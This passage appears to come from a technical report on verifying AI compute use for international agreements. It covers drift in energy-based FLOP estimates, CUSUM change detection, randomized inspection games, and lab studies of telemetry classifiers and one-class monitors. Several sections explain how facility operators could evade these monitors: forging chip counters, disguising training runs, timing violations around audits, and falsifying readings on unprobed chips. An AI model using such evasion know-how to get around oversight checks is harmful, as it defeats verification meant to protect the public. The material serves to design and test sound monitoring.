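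The drift variance is the weak point of the formula, because the verifier has to estimate it from repeated audits or from records of similar facilities. If two audits are 17 weeks apart and each has a standard error of 3%, their results would typically differ by about 6 percentage points with a drift variance of 1 and by about 9 with a drift variance of 4. A difference of 7 points is compatible with either variance, but the formula gives an interval of 17 weeks for a variance of 1 and only 4 weeks for a variance of 4.

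The formula also fails when drift has a steady direction. After 17 weeks, random changes of about one point a week add up to a typical error of 4 points, because many of them cancel, while a steady change of one point a week adds up to 17. In *Calculating Interval Uncertainties for Calibration Standards That Drift with Time*, Delker, Solomon and Auden fit a line to past calibrations of standards with predictable drift and add a term for drift to the stated uncertainty. The same approach could suit a facility whose software becomes a little more efficient every month, if the verifier has enough past audits to fit a line.

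### Sudden changes

New chips or a new number format can suddenly change the relation between energy use and computing. If a software update in week 3 cuts the energy per operation by a fifth, a verifier that waits until the audit in week 17 to recalibrate will underestimate computing by 20% for 14 weeks.

An agreement could require the operator to report new chip models, changes of number format, major software updates and large changes in the models it serves, and each report could trigger an audit to recalibrate the monitoring. For new chips, the manufacturer's power rating is a poor substitute for an audit. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) tested both approaches on servers with Nvidia's H100 chip. A power model fitted to measured training jobs predicted their power draw with an average error of 11.5%, while methods based on the rating were off by 27–37%.

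Some changes will go unreported, so the verifier also needs a test that runs on the continuous record. One candidate is the ratio of metered energy to declared computing. It changes when the cost per operation changes, when the mix changes, and when undeclared work adds to the energy. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for a small but lasting change in such a series. Let x be this week's deviation from the usual ratio, in standard deviations. The test updates a running sum S by the rule

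new S = max(0, old S + x − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The subtraction of 0.5 keeps the sum near zero while the deviations are only noise. This version looks for increases, and a second sum with the sign of x reversed would look for decreases.

Suppose h is 4 and the ratio comes in 1.3, 0.9, 1.6, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.0 standard deviations high in six consecutive weeks. The sum rises to 0.8, 1.2, 2.3, 2.9, 3.8 and 4.3, and the alarm sounds in the sixth week, even though no single week was unusual enough to attract attention.

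A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. The table gives rough averages from a standard approximation that assumes weekly deviations are independent and normally distributed.

| Threshold h | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a lasting rise of 1 standard deviation | Weeks to detect a rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 4 |

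For comparison, an alarm that sounds only when a single week's reading is 3 standard deviations above normal would give a false alarm about once every 740 weeks, but it would take 44 weeks on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging change-detection tests by their worst-case average delay, for a given average time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts how later work proved CUSUM exactly optimal by that standard. The result assumes that the analyst knows how the readings behave before and after the change, which a verifier would know only roughly. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) also calls the standard pessimistic, because it assumes the least favourable readings before the change.

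The right threshold depends on how many facilities the verifier watches and how many extra audits it can carry out. With 50 facilities and h at 4, there would be a false alarm at one of them about every seven weeks, and each might require an audit. Raising h to 5 lengthens that interval to about 19 weeks, but detecting a small change takes two weeks longer. If the weekly deviations are correlated, as they may be when one large job runs for months, false alarms will be more frequent than the table indicates.

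Running the same test on audit results instead of the weekly record would be much too slow. If audits happen every 17 weeks and a change shifts their results by one standard deviation, a test that needs eight audits to detect the change takes more than two and a half years.

### Audits the operator cannot predict

An audit every 17 weeks would be easy to schedule, and rules on power-plant emissions require regular tests of monitoring equipment. A fixed schedule works for a meter that ages, because ageing does not depend on when inspectors come. However, it also helps a dishonest operator, who can plan around the dates.

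Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a version in which the operator can count the inspector's visits and breaks the agreement at most once. The inspector catches the violation only if a visit falls in the same period.

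The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose the operator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspection date is fixed, the operator violates in the other period and gains 1. Suppose instead that the verifier inspects in period one with probability p and otherwise waits for period two. An operator that violates in period one gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p, for an average gain of 1 − 2p. An operator that waits and sees an inspection in period one can violate safely in period two and gain 1. If it sees no inspection, it knows one is coming and complies, so waiting gains it p on average. The verifier does best by making these two average gains equal, which happens when p is 1/3. The operator's average gain is then 1/3, compared with 1 under a fixed date.

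The probability is below one half because an inspection deters only while it remains unused. This also holds in longer games. By von Stengel's formula, a verifier with three audits for 12 months, and the same gain and penalty, should audit in the first month with a probability of about 22%. The probability for the second month is then 16% if the verifier audited in the first and 24% if it didn't. The operator's average gain is 0.55. With a penalty ten times the gain, that average falls to about 0.05. Under a fixed calendar, the size of the penalty would make no difference because the operator would never incur it.

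The verifier can publish its method as long as it keeps the dates secret. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), discusses inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. In von Stengel's version of this idea, an inspector who commits to the random schedule leads the operator to obey the rules for as long as inspections remain.

Dresher's game fits a violation that leaves no trace once the period is over. If traces remain until the next audit, the verifier will eventually find them, and the question is how soon. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) analyses a period that ends with a thorough inspection and includes one extra inspection before then. The operator chooses in advance when to start a violation and wants it to last as long as possible. If the period is a year and the extra inspection always takes place halfway through,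 a violation can last 26 weeks. With the best random timing, the expected time to detection is the length of the period divided by e (about 2.718), or 19 weeks. To get this timing, the verifier draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and inspects after 52 × (1 − e^(−u)) weeks. The extra inspection then never takes place after week 33, because the thorough one is close enough by then.

Random timing loses its advantage in another of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, where the operator sees the extra inspection and can react to it. The operator can start its violation on the first day, so that it lasts until the extra inspection, or just after the inspectors leave, so that it lasts until the end of the year. The two durations always add up to 52 weeks, so one of the two plans gives an average of at least 26 weeks whatever the verifier does, and a fixed mid-year visit is as good as a random one.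 Avenhaus and Krieger find that the best inspection times are fixed in all of their continuous-time models where the operator can adapt during the year.

For AI computing, the case for surprise audits is therefore strongest when evidence disappears quickly or when the operator can't tell that it has been checked. An operator is likely to notice a visit to a data centre. Logs and saved copies of models may preserve evidence for months, but only if the operator can't delete them. Surprise also protects the calibration, which an operator could skew by changing what it runs on the day of the audit.

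Making audits unpredictable conflicts to some extent with the interval formula. A verifier that audits each week with a probability of 1 in 17 would average one audit every 17 weeks, but more than a third of the gaps would be longer than that. It could instead divide the year into nine-week blocks and audit in one randomly chosen week of each. The gap between audits would then never exceed 17 weeks, but the verifier would have to carry out about six audits a year instead of three. After an early audit, the operator would still know that it would not be audited again until the next block, unless the verifier kept an extra audit or two in reserve.

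### Remedies compared

A verifier can also choose an estimate that is less sensitive to drift. The table below applies five methods to the facility from the mix example, after training has fallen from 70% to 30% of its operations. The true amount is 100 trillion FLOP in both columns. In the right-hand column, new software has also cut the energy use of inference from 2.5 to 2.0 joules per trillion FLOP without the verifier's knowledge.

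| Method | Estimate when only the mix changes (205 joules) | Estimate when inference also gets cheaper (170 joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Old single factor of 1.45 | 141 | 117 |
| Separate factor for each kind of work | 100 | 86 |
| Single factor reweighted by an audited mix | 100 | 83 |
| Power combined with a second proxy | 100 | 88 |
| Worst-case bounds | 82 to 205 | 68 to 170 |

The old factor does better in the right-hand column only because its two errors partly cancel.

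To use separate factors for training and inference, the verifier must know how much energy went to each. It can measure this if they run in different halls with their own meters. Otherwise it depends on the operator's labels or on a classifier that may also drift. At the original 70% mix, labelling a tenth of the training energy as inference would make the total only 4% too low but the training figure 10% too low.

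Reweighting needs only the overall shares, which inspectors can estimate from a random sample. If they classify 100 randomly chosen units of computing and find 30% training, the standard error of that share is about 4.6 percentage points, which adds about 3.4% to the error of the estimate. The method assumes that the relation between the kind of work and its cost per operation has not changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating the shares of two categories in new data, describes a change in such a relation as the hardest case and reports no known method of this type designed to counter it. Correcting the 83 in the table would require a new measurement of the cost per operation.

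A second proxy supplies another equation. Suppose each trillion FLOP of training produces 4 units of network traffic and each trillion FLOP of inference produces 1 (more invented numbers). With T and I for the two amounts in trillions of FLOP, readings of 205 joules and 190 units of traffic give

T + 2.5 × I = 205
4 × T + I = 190

The only solution is 30 trillion for training and 70 trillion for inference, so the verifier can track the mix every week without an audit. The method works only if the two proxies respond to training and inference in different proportions. It also uses both proxies to solve for the two unknowns, which leaves no measurement to check the result. If inference becomes more efficient, the equations still have a solution, 34 trillion for training and 54 trillion for inference, and nothing in it reveals the error. A third proxy could reveal the inconsistency, provided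 the operator does not control that instrument too.

Worst-case bounds don't require an estimate of the mix. If every trillion FLOP uses between 1.0 and 2.5 joules, then 205 joules corresponds to between 82 and 205 trillion FLOP. The true total lies in that range for every possible mix. The range remained valid when inference began using less energy, because 2.0 joules per trillion FLOP is within the assumed limits. If a new chip needed only 0.5 joules per trillion FLOP, the range would no longer be guaranteed to contain the true total.

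Bounds on undeclared work can be very wide on real hardware. For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power record alone could not rule out undeclared work of 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The strongest set of extra checks they considered, which included re-running the declared work under observed conditions, reduced this to 0.059 times capacity. Their method assumes every unknown takes its least favourable value at once, which may be impossible on a real chip, so the true margin may be smaller.

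Loose bounds can still decide easy cases. At 1.0 joule per trillion FLOP, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 gigawatt-hours. In a year, a facility that averages 300 kilowatts uses less than that, so it could not have reached the threshold under any mix. At 500 kilowatts, the bounds on a year's compute are about 6 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier would need an audit to narrow them.

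## Laboratory tests of proxies calibrated on known workloads

The worked examples so far mostly used invented figures for energy use. Researchers have begun to measure real ones by running known jobs, fitting a rule to some of them, and testing it on the rest. Their knowledge of the jobs takes the place of an audit. Some experiments estimate how much computing took place, and others classify what kind it was. Changing the chip reduces the accuracy of the estimates far more than that of the classifications.

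### Estimating the amount from energy

In 2026 one researcher tried to estimate training FLOP on a workstation with two linked Nvidia V100 chips. The estimator had no access to the code of the jobs. It used the power that each chip reported twice a second, the share of time that each chip's memory interface was active, and the volume of data that passed between the chips. Its formula extends the relation P = rF + P₀ by giving data movement an energy cost of its own:

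operations = (E − a × M − b × L − p × t)/r

E is the energy in joules that the two chips used above their idle level. M is the data moved between the chips' memory and their arithmetic units, and L is the data sent over the link, both in terabytes. The constants a and b are the joules used per terabyte of M and L, respectively. The term p × t is the overhead of running any job, where p is a fixed number of watts and t is the job's length in seconds. Subtracting the energy for data movement and overhead from E leaves the energy used for arithmetic. Dividing that by r, the joules per trillion operations, gives the number of operations in trillions.

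M is a rough estimate. The chip reports how much of the time its memory interface is active, not how much data passes through it, so the estimator multiplies the active time by the interface's top speed of 900 gigabytes a second. If the interface were active but running at half speed, the estimate would be twice the true amount.

The test jobs trained small language models on random text. They differed in the size and shape of the model, the length of the text passages and the number of passages processed together. Of 91 configurations, the researcher kept the 88 in which the chips were active at least 80% of the time, and ran each of them ten times. The researcher got the true operation counts from software that calculates them from the sizes of the matrices a job multiplies. For example, multiplying two matrices that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about 2 billion operations.

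The researcher then drew two thirds of the configurations at random, fitted the constants to them, and tested the formula on the remaining third. Over 200 such splits, the median error was 15.1%. Using power alone, without the memory and link data, reduced it to 12.9%. A small neural network working on quantities derived from all three signals reached 10.4%.

The formula with less information likely did better in part because each extra constant is subject to the problem that Mani and colleagues found with weights estimated from few audits. This result helps verifiers, because a power meter is much easier to install than taps on the links between chips.

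A median error of 10.4% means that the estimates for half of the jobs were off by more than that. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 15%, and a 95% interval extends about 30% to each side. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then be too imprecise to show whether the job had passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Monitoring for longer may not reduce the error. The jobs in the test varied in design and speed, but all ran for about the same time. A real training run can keep one design for months, and if the formula misjudges that design by 15%, the total will be wrong by 15% however long the monitoring lasts. Random audits would correct this better. If a facility ran a different design every week, with errors that scattered as they did on the V100s, six audits in a year would bring the standard error of the annual total down to about 6%, by the formula for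 the difference estimator.

The same researcher had earlier tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia chip. There, 21 configurations passed the 80% requirement, and each split used 14 for calibration and seven for testing. The mean error was 4.5%, with almost no average bias, but 59% of the splits contained at least one job with an error above 10%. Two configurations with consistently large errors would be enough to produce roughly that figure, because a random draw of seven out of 21 includes at least one of any given pair 57% of the time. A good average can therefore hide a few configurations that the method always gets wrong, and a verifier can't know in advance whether the operator uses one of them.

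Errors were larger on the V100s than on the Jetson, and neither test closely resembles a modern data centre. The V100 is several generations old, and two chips exchange far less data than thousands do. The models were tiny, and each test used a single number format. The same person built the estimator and chose the jobs, and nobody else appears to have repeated the work on newer chips. The error at a real facility could be much larger, or it could be smaller if the operator runs only a few designs and inspectors can calibrate for each one.

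### One chip, one calibration

A larger experiment shows how much of the error comes from using one rule for different conditions. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation of LLM Training*, measured almost 3,000 training runs on six chip models, five from Nvidia and one from AMD. They predicted power from the rate of computing, whereas a verifier would infer the rate of computing from power. A straight line fitted the data reasonably well for every chip, but each chip needed its own line. Each additional percentage point of peak speed added 1.21 watts on the AMD chip and 4.49 watts, 3.7 times as much, on Nvidia's A100.

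When Enskat and Wiesner fitted one line per chip, their power predictions were off by about 10% on average. The error fell to about 1% when they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of text passages the chip processes together). The length of the passages made no measurable difference.

The 1% figure is optimistic because it measures how well the lines fit the runs used to produce them. Each line was fitted to only six configurations (three model families at two passage lengths each), and passage length had little effect. A verifier would also need to know the format and batch size. A power meter does not show these, so the operator would have to declare them and inspectors would have to check.

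Percentage errors also grow when a verifier uses the line in reverse, to estimate computing from power, because much of a chip's power does not go into arithmetic. On the A100, the largest batches drew 307 watts on average and reached 28% of peak speed. An 11% error in power, the average for that chip with a single line, is about 34 watts. At 4.49 watts per percentage point of peak speed, that is 7.5 points, or more than a quarter of the computing.

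The relation no longer holds when a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. With a batch of one, the A100 ran at 0.4% of peak speed but drew 189 watts. Each operation therefore used roughly 40 times as much energy as in the largest batches, including idle power. A single line for all conditions underpredicted power by 70 to 120 watts on the data-centre chips in this range, so a verifier using it to infer computation from power would overestimate how much took place. Enskat and Wiesner did not test inference, but they expect a similar problem when a model produces text one token at a time. If they are right, the energy per operation could differ between training and some kinds of inference by much more than the factor of 2.5 in the earlier mix example.

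Estimates of computing also depend on how inspectors measure the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues added varying amounts of matrix multiplication to a fixed ten-second window on an A100 and measured how much the energy rose. For 16-bit numbers, each extra operation used 0.77 picojoules. Dividing total energy by total operations gave a figure 0.39 picojoules higher, because it included the chip's baseline power. A verifier that used the higher figure and also subtracted idle power from its meter readings would account for idle power twice and miss about a third of the computing.

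### Recognising training from on-chip readings

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Training accounted for 867 of the runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They logged nine on-chip readings every second.

They cut each record into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers, including averages, spreads and measures of how regularly a signal repeats. A random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. They kept all windows from one run together, so the classifier was never tested on a run that was partly in the data used to build it. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the windows that showed training and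 mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training.

The classifier needs the pattern of activity over time to separate training from other workloads, because the level of activity alone is not enough. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 chip and calculated how many operations each performed per byte of data moved, a common way to characterise a job. For 101 of them, the result fell within the range typical of training.

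A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low, but a chip that serves users around the clock produces 2,880 windows a day, of which about 88 would look like training. No verifier could send an inspector for each of those. It could use the overall share of flagged windows instead. If s is the true share of chip time spent on training, the classifier will flag a share of

0.989 × s + 0.0306 × (1 − s)

At a facility with 30% training, the classifier flags 32% of windows, which is close enough for most purposes. At a facility with 1% training, it flags 4%, four times the true share. A verifier that knows both error rates can correct this by solving the formula for the true share, s, as long as the rates stay the same.

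The correction can drift. If a facility that does no training starts serving a new model, and the classifier mislabels 5% of windows as training instead of 3%, the corrected estimate of training rises from zero to 2%. This hardly affects an estimate of total computing, but at a site with 10,000 chips it looks like 200 chips training continuously. Inspectors can update the error rates by checking a random sample of windows.

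### Recognising training from a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp used the current probe on a single H200 chip to record 930 traces of five seconds each. The traces covered 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training. The classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work, and was right 97% of the time on models absent from its calibration data. Always guessing training, the most common class, would have been right 55% of the time.

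Training differed from inference mainly by a drop in the chip's current at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. The current drops because memory speed limits the update, so the chip does less arithmetic. Inference does not include this update.

When Gargiulo and Kulp thinned the data from the probe's ten million samples a second to about 38,000, the classifier was still 95% accurate. Nearly all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of a training step differed most clearly below 200. Cheaper recording equipment might therefore be enough. But even the thinned data has thousands of times more samples than the ten a second that a facility meter might supply, so this result is weak evidence about how well the classifier would work with one.

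The 97% is also based on fewer than 930 independent cases, because each model contributed 40 of the 930 traces, and those 40 probably resemble one another. If the classifier misread every trace from one model, overall accuracy would drop by more than four points. The inference jobs only processed prompts, while most commercial services also generate text. Every trace came from the same chip, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier would work on another one.

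### Calibration data from other chips

Rahman and Tajdari tested the effect of changing chips by fitting the classifier on some chip models and applying it to others.

| Chips in the calibration data | Accuracy on the target chip |
|---|---|
| One consumer chip, with a data-centre chip as target | Often below 50% |
| One data-centre chip, with another data-centre chip as target | Above 90% |
| The target chip only | 95.1% to 100% |
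| The eight other models, without the target | 99.4% to 100% |
| All nine models, including the target | 100% on undisguised work |

A classifier calibrated only on a gaming or laptop chip can do worse than a coin toss on a data-centre chip. When calibrated on recordings from eight chip models, it was 100% accurate on a ninth it had never seen, except when the ninth was the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. Adding the target chip to the calibration data therefore improved accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Recordings from the other eight chips even worked slightly better than recordings from the target alone. On the laptop chip, for instance, accuracy was 95.1% with its own recordings and 100% with those of the other eight.

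These figures may understate how hard it is to classify jobs on a new chip. The held-out chip usually ran jobs that the calibration data already included from other chips, so only the hardware was new. The calibration data also tended to include chips similar to the held-out one. When the H200 was held out, for example, the data still included two H100 models with the same basic design. The B200 was the only data-centre chip of its generation in the collection. All nine chips came from Nvidia, so the test does not cover AMD's chips or those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

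Classification transfers better than estimates of the amount of compute partly because it can ignore how much power a chip draws. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use, the step that separates training from inference uses only the shape and rhythm of the signals, not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier likewise uses 30 features that stay the same if the whole signal becomes stronger or weaker. Estimates of FLOP depend on the absolute levels that these classifiers discard.

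### When to recalibrate

A verifier with a broad collection of recordings could thus keep its classifier when a facility installs another Nvidia chip, and run a few known jobs to check that it still works. But to estimate the amount of computation, the verifier would have to recalibrate for the new chip before using the meter readings. Enskat and Wiesner expect one set of measurements per chip model to be enough. That would make the work manageable, since inspectors could measure a model once and apply the result at many sites, but it assumes that individual chips of the same model behave alike, which they did not test in their experiment.

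New workloads on the same chip affect both tasks. For estimating amount, the most important changes to look for are in number format and batch size. For classification, Rahman and Tajdari left out one ordinary workload at a time and averaged 97.6%, close to the 97% that Gargiulo and Kulp found for new models. But these experiments take their new cases from existing collections. When a researcher holds back a random third of 88 similar configurations, most of those held back closely resemble others in the calibration data. If a facility adopts a new model design or a new way of serving users, its workloads may fall outside the calibrated range altogether. Holding out whole families of jobs, such as everything with long text passages, would be a harder and more realistic test.

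None of the experiments shows how quickly a calibration goes out of date. The Jetson jobs ran back to back in one session. On the V100s, the calibration and test groups both contained recordings from all ten rounds, so they differed in configuration but not in date. The two classifier studies assigned their runs or models to groups at random rather than by date.

The closest evidence on drift over time comes from Enskat and Wiesner, who ran each configuration four times with long gaps in between. Average power varied between repeats by about 1% or less on most chips, and by 1.7% on the worst. A chip that keeps running the same software seems to draw much the same power, so changes in what a facility runs are probably a bigger problem than changes in the chip itself. However, the repeats all belonged to one experiment, with no new drivers or software in between. To measure drift properly,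 researchers would have to keep a calibration fixed through several months of a facility's ordinary updates, then test it on new recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their traces, which could be a starting point for such a test.

### Who controls the readings

High accuracy matters little if the operator can change the data. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips. Even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its own use. The chip's protected mode does not solve the problem, because it is not designed to stop advanced physical attacks and other researchers have broken it at low cost.

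Rahman and Tajdari say a trustworthy version would need a way to read the counters that the operator can't alter, a signature on the data so that nobody can swap in an old recording, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such protected counters and software do not exist yet. The 98.2% therefore describes what a verifier could achieve if someone first solved the hardware problem. It applies more readily to a cloud company checking its customers, because the company, not the customer, controls the host.

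Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid relying on trusted counters by having the verifier send the chip a fresh puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, and time the answer. A chip busy with other work should take longer. Another test checks for delays that would show data is being fetched from elsewhere instead of from the chip's own memory. The puzzles use power and computing time, and they require another calibration because the verifier has to know how fast an idle chip would answer. Monfared and colleagues call the results indicators of use, not proof. Kimpson and colleagues object that the puzzles still run on the operator's hardware.

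To mislead a probe on the supply cable, the operator has to change what the chip does, which is harder than editing a log and slows the work down. But the verifier gives up eight of nine signals and has to install and protect a physical instrument, which Gargiulo and Kulp think would probably require someone on site all the time. Kimpson's proposed reference recordings rely on the same kind of probe. Deliberate disguise lowered accuracy with both kinds of reading. In the hardest unfamiliar cases, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 43–87% of training and Gargiulo and Kulp's recognised 48–88%, while the median error of the V100 estimator rose to about 25%.

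Power readings from the chip and from the wall can also be checked against each other. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a consumer smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the power that the chip reported. Over 13 ordinary workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, on top of 76 watts for the rest of the machine. The typical second-to-second error was 38 watts, so a cheap plug could reveal a large, sustained false report but not a small one. Enskat and Wiesner found a much closer match on two chips under steady load.

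Almost no experiments so far have used verifier-controlled sensors to estimate the amount of computation. The V100, Jetson and A100 experiments all relied on power sensors built into the hardware, and the current probe can't measure total energy. Estimating FLOP with an independent meter should be possible because wall power closely follows the chip's own power readings. But such a meter would also include the power used by processors, fans and power supplies, and someone would have to measure how much this reduces accuracy.

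To save money, a verifier might log on-chip readings from every chip and put its own probes on only a random sample, treating the probes as audits. It could then use the difference estimator to correct the whole record. But a probe has to be in place while a job runs, and an operator that can see which chips have probes could report honestly for those and falsify the rest. The verifier would therefore have to fit identical housings to all the chips and keep secret which ones contain a working probe.

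In a follow-up project described on Manifund, a research funding site, Rahman acknowledges that an operator could feed false readings to the original classifier. He now also plans to surround six gaming chips with external sensors (a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a current probe) and repeat the experiments on them.

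## Tests that compare live readings with a recording of declared work

The classifiers in the previous section learned from examples of training, inference and other work, and could fail on kinds of jobs missing from those examples. A verifier with a recording of declared, permitted work can instead fit a model to that recording alone and raise an alarm when later readings depart from it. This one-class method needs no examples of forbidden work, because it treats anything unlike the recording as undeclared.

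### Recording with inspectors present

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. While they can see what the chips are running, the inspectors record signals such as power draw and network traffic. After their access ends, the verifier monitors only the signals. If the operator later claims that some chips are serving a particular model, the verifier compares those chips' signals with the recording of that model.

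Scher and Thiergart expect this comparison to work better than a classifier built elsewhere. The recording comes from the operator's own chips, software and models, which the verifier may be unable to obtain. To go unnoticed, hidden work would also have to resemble a specific declared job, which is harder than looking unlike training. A few recordings might cover most chips, since large-scale inference tends to concentrate on a small number of popular models. Inspectors may not need to see sensitive requests, because a model should produce much the same signals when answering questions about sports as when answering questions about cybersecurity.

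Inspectors would still learn a lot. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until some of what they know is out of date. Inspectors would also need access again whenever the operator introduced work with a new signature. In a variant from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier runs the declared jobs on its own secured cluster of similar chips and makes the recording there. The operator has no control over the recording session, but the chips could contain a hidden backdoor. The recording also has to match readings from different hardware than the cluster it was made on.

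### A test on one H200

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that used an external sensor to compare live readings with a recording of declared work. He clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours across 62 runs. The declared work consisted of a small language model generating text, the same model reading prompts, and the chip sitting idle. Other runs contained training, some of it disguised, and non-AI work.

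Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features that measure the shape and rhythm of the current but not its overall strength. He then fitted an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the data at random until each window is separated from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate, so they get higher anomaly scores. He trained the forest on 680 windows of declared work, a little under an hour in total.

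Kimpson used a second recording to set the threshold. It contained another 340 windows, half of text generation and half of idling, and the threshold was the score that 5% of them exceeded. The two recordings together form the reference. During monitoring, a new window started every second and overlapped the one before. An alarm began when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold, and ended after five in a row scored below it.

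With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. Excluding 47 that started while an alarm was already on, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, about as fast as the alarm rule allows. Kimpson counted those 47 as detected because the check flagged few windows in the gaps between episodes.

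The test-day results are stronger evidence than the 99.9%, which comes largely from the data Kimpson used to develop the method. But the threshold for the test day came from recordings made a day later, whereas a real verifier would have to set it in advance. The disguises did not adapt to the detector or include the type that had lowered accuracy most in earlier studies.

Permitted and forbidden work also scored close together. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work from 0.66 to 0.71. The threshold was 0.629, but when Kimpson resampled the two runs it was based on, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. The hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658, so the check would still have caught it at the highest of those thresholds, but by a margin as small as 0.017.

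The monitor was also correctly in alarm for 99.8% of an hour of undeclared non-AI work. A classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same chip raised no alarm during that hour and detected the same 188 episodes. However, it raised three false alarms in 28 minutes of text generation, where the one-class monitor raised none.

### Stability over five days

Kimpson recorded text generation on four days within a five-day period. The check flagged 5 of the 850 windows, each the first window of its run. Three of the five runs were part of the reference, so the two from the test day are a fairer test. The check flagged 0.6% of the windows in those two runs.

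Idling was less stable. The check flagged 9% of idle windows on the day used to set the threshold, compared with 0.1% the day before. The equipment may be partly responsible because it had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate. Such fluctuations show up in the data as slower ones that did not occur. Kimpson estimates that this false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one on an idle chip. He did not test whether a filter would change the results.

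References from a single session did much worse. When Kimpson fitted a reference to ten windows from about four minutes of text generation, it flagged 29% of the text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The test used very little data and a different rule for flagging, so the 29% is not comparable with the 0.6% above. Still, the result suggests that the fine pattern of the current varies more from day to day than average power does. Kimpson would address this by spreading the reference over several sessions.

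Five days are far too few to estimate the drift variance in the earlier interval formula. The chip ran the same small model throughout, and the experiment did not test how the signature responds to a software update, a new way of serving users or a hot summer. A verifier would therefore have no evidence on whether a reference can be reused for 17 weeks.

### How finely to define the declared work

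An operator might declare that a chip runs inference on a certain model, but one recording of that model may not be enough to check the claim. Reading prompts keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while generating text leaves them waiting for memory, so the two load the chip differently. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the check flagged all of the prompt reading, although the model and chip were the same. Once the reference included both kinds of work, a single detector accepted both.

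*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reversed this arrangement by using training as the reference. It tested whether a chip was training a language model, as an operator might declare. The experiment fitted a one-class model to power readings from one chip, using only training runs of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Training runs of Qwen, Alibaba's family, were close to that reference. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, were further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary.

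A recording of one model family's training thus covered training of another, whereas Kimpson's recording of text generation didn't even cover prompt reading by the same model. Llama and Qwen both learn to predict the next word, so their training steps follow a similar pattern. These results suggest that a verifier should group jobs by how they load the chip rather than by model name. But a test that accepts Qwen training based on a recording of Llama training cannot confirm which model the operator is training. The BERT result shows that similarity is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much a job may differ from the recording and still count as permitted work.

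The workshop experiment used on-chip telemetry and Kimpson's used an off-chip sensor, but each covered only a single chip. Scher and Thiergart are writing about clusters, and they leave open whether the same model would have the same signature on 16 chips as on 128.

The number of recordings could grow quickly at a facility that serves many models. Suppose it has 20 kinds of declared work and inspectors record each for 15 minutes on four different days. The recordings take only 20 hours of chip time, but inspectors must visit on at least four days and return for every new kind of work. Each addition to the declaration also widens the range of readings that count as normal, which may leave more room for hidden work. Kimpson did not test how accuracy changes as the declaration grows.

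### Incomplete and contaminated recordings

If the reference recording leaves out some of the declared work, the verifier can usually tell, because the monitor raises alarms when that work runs. Kimpson tested this by building a reference from text generation alone. The monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless until someone repairs the reference.

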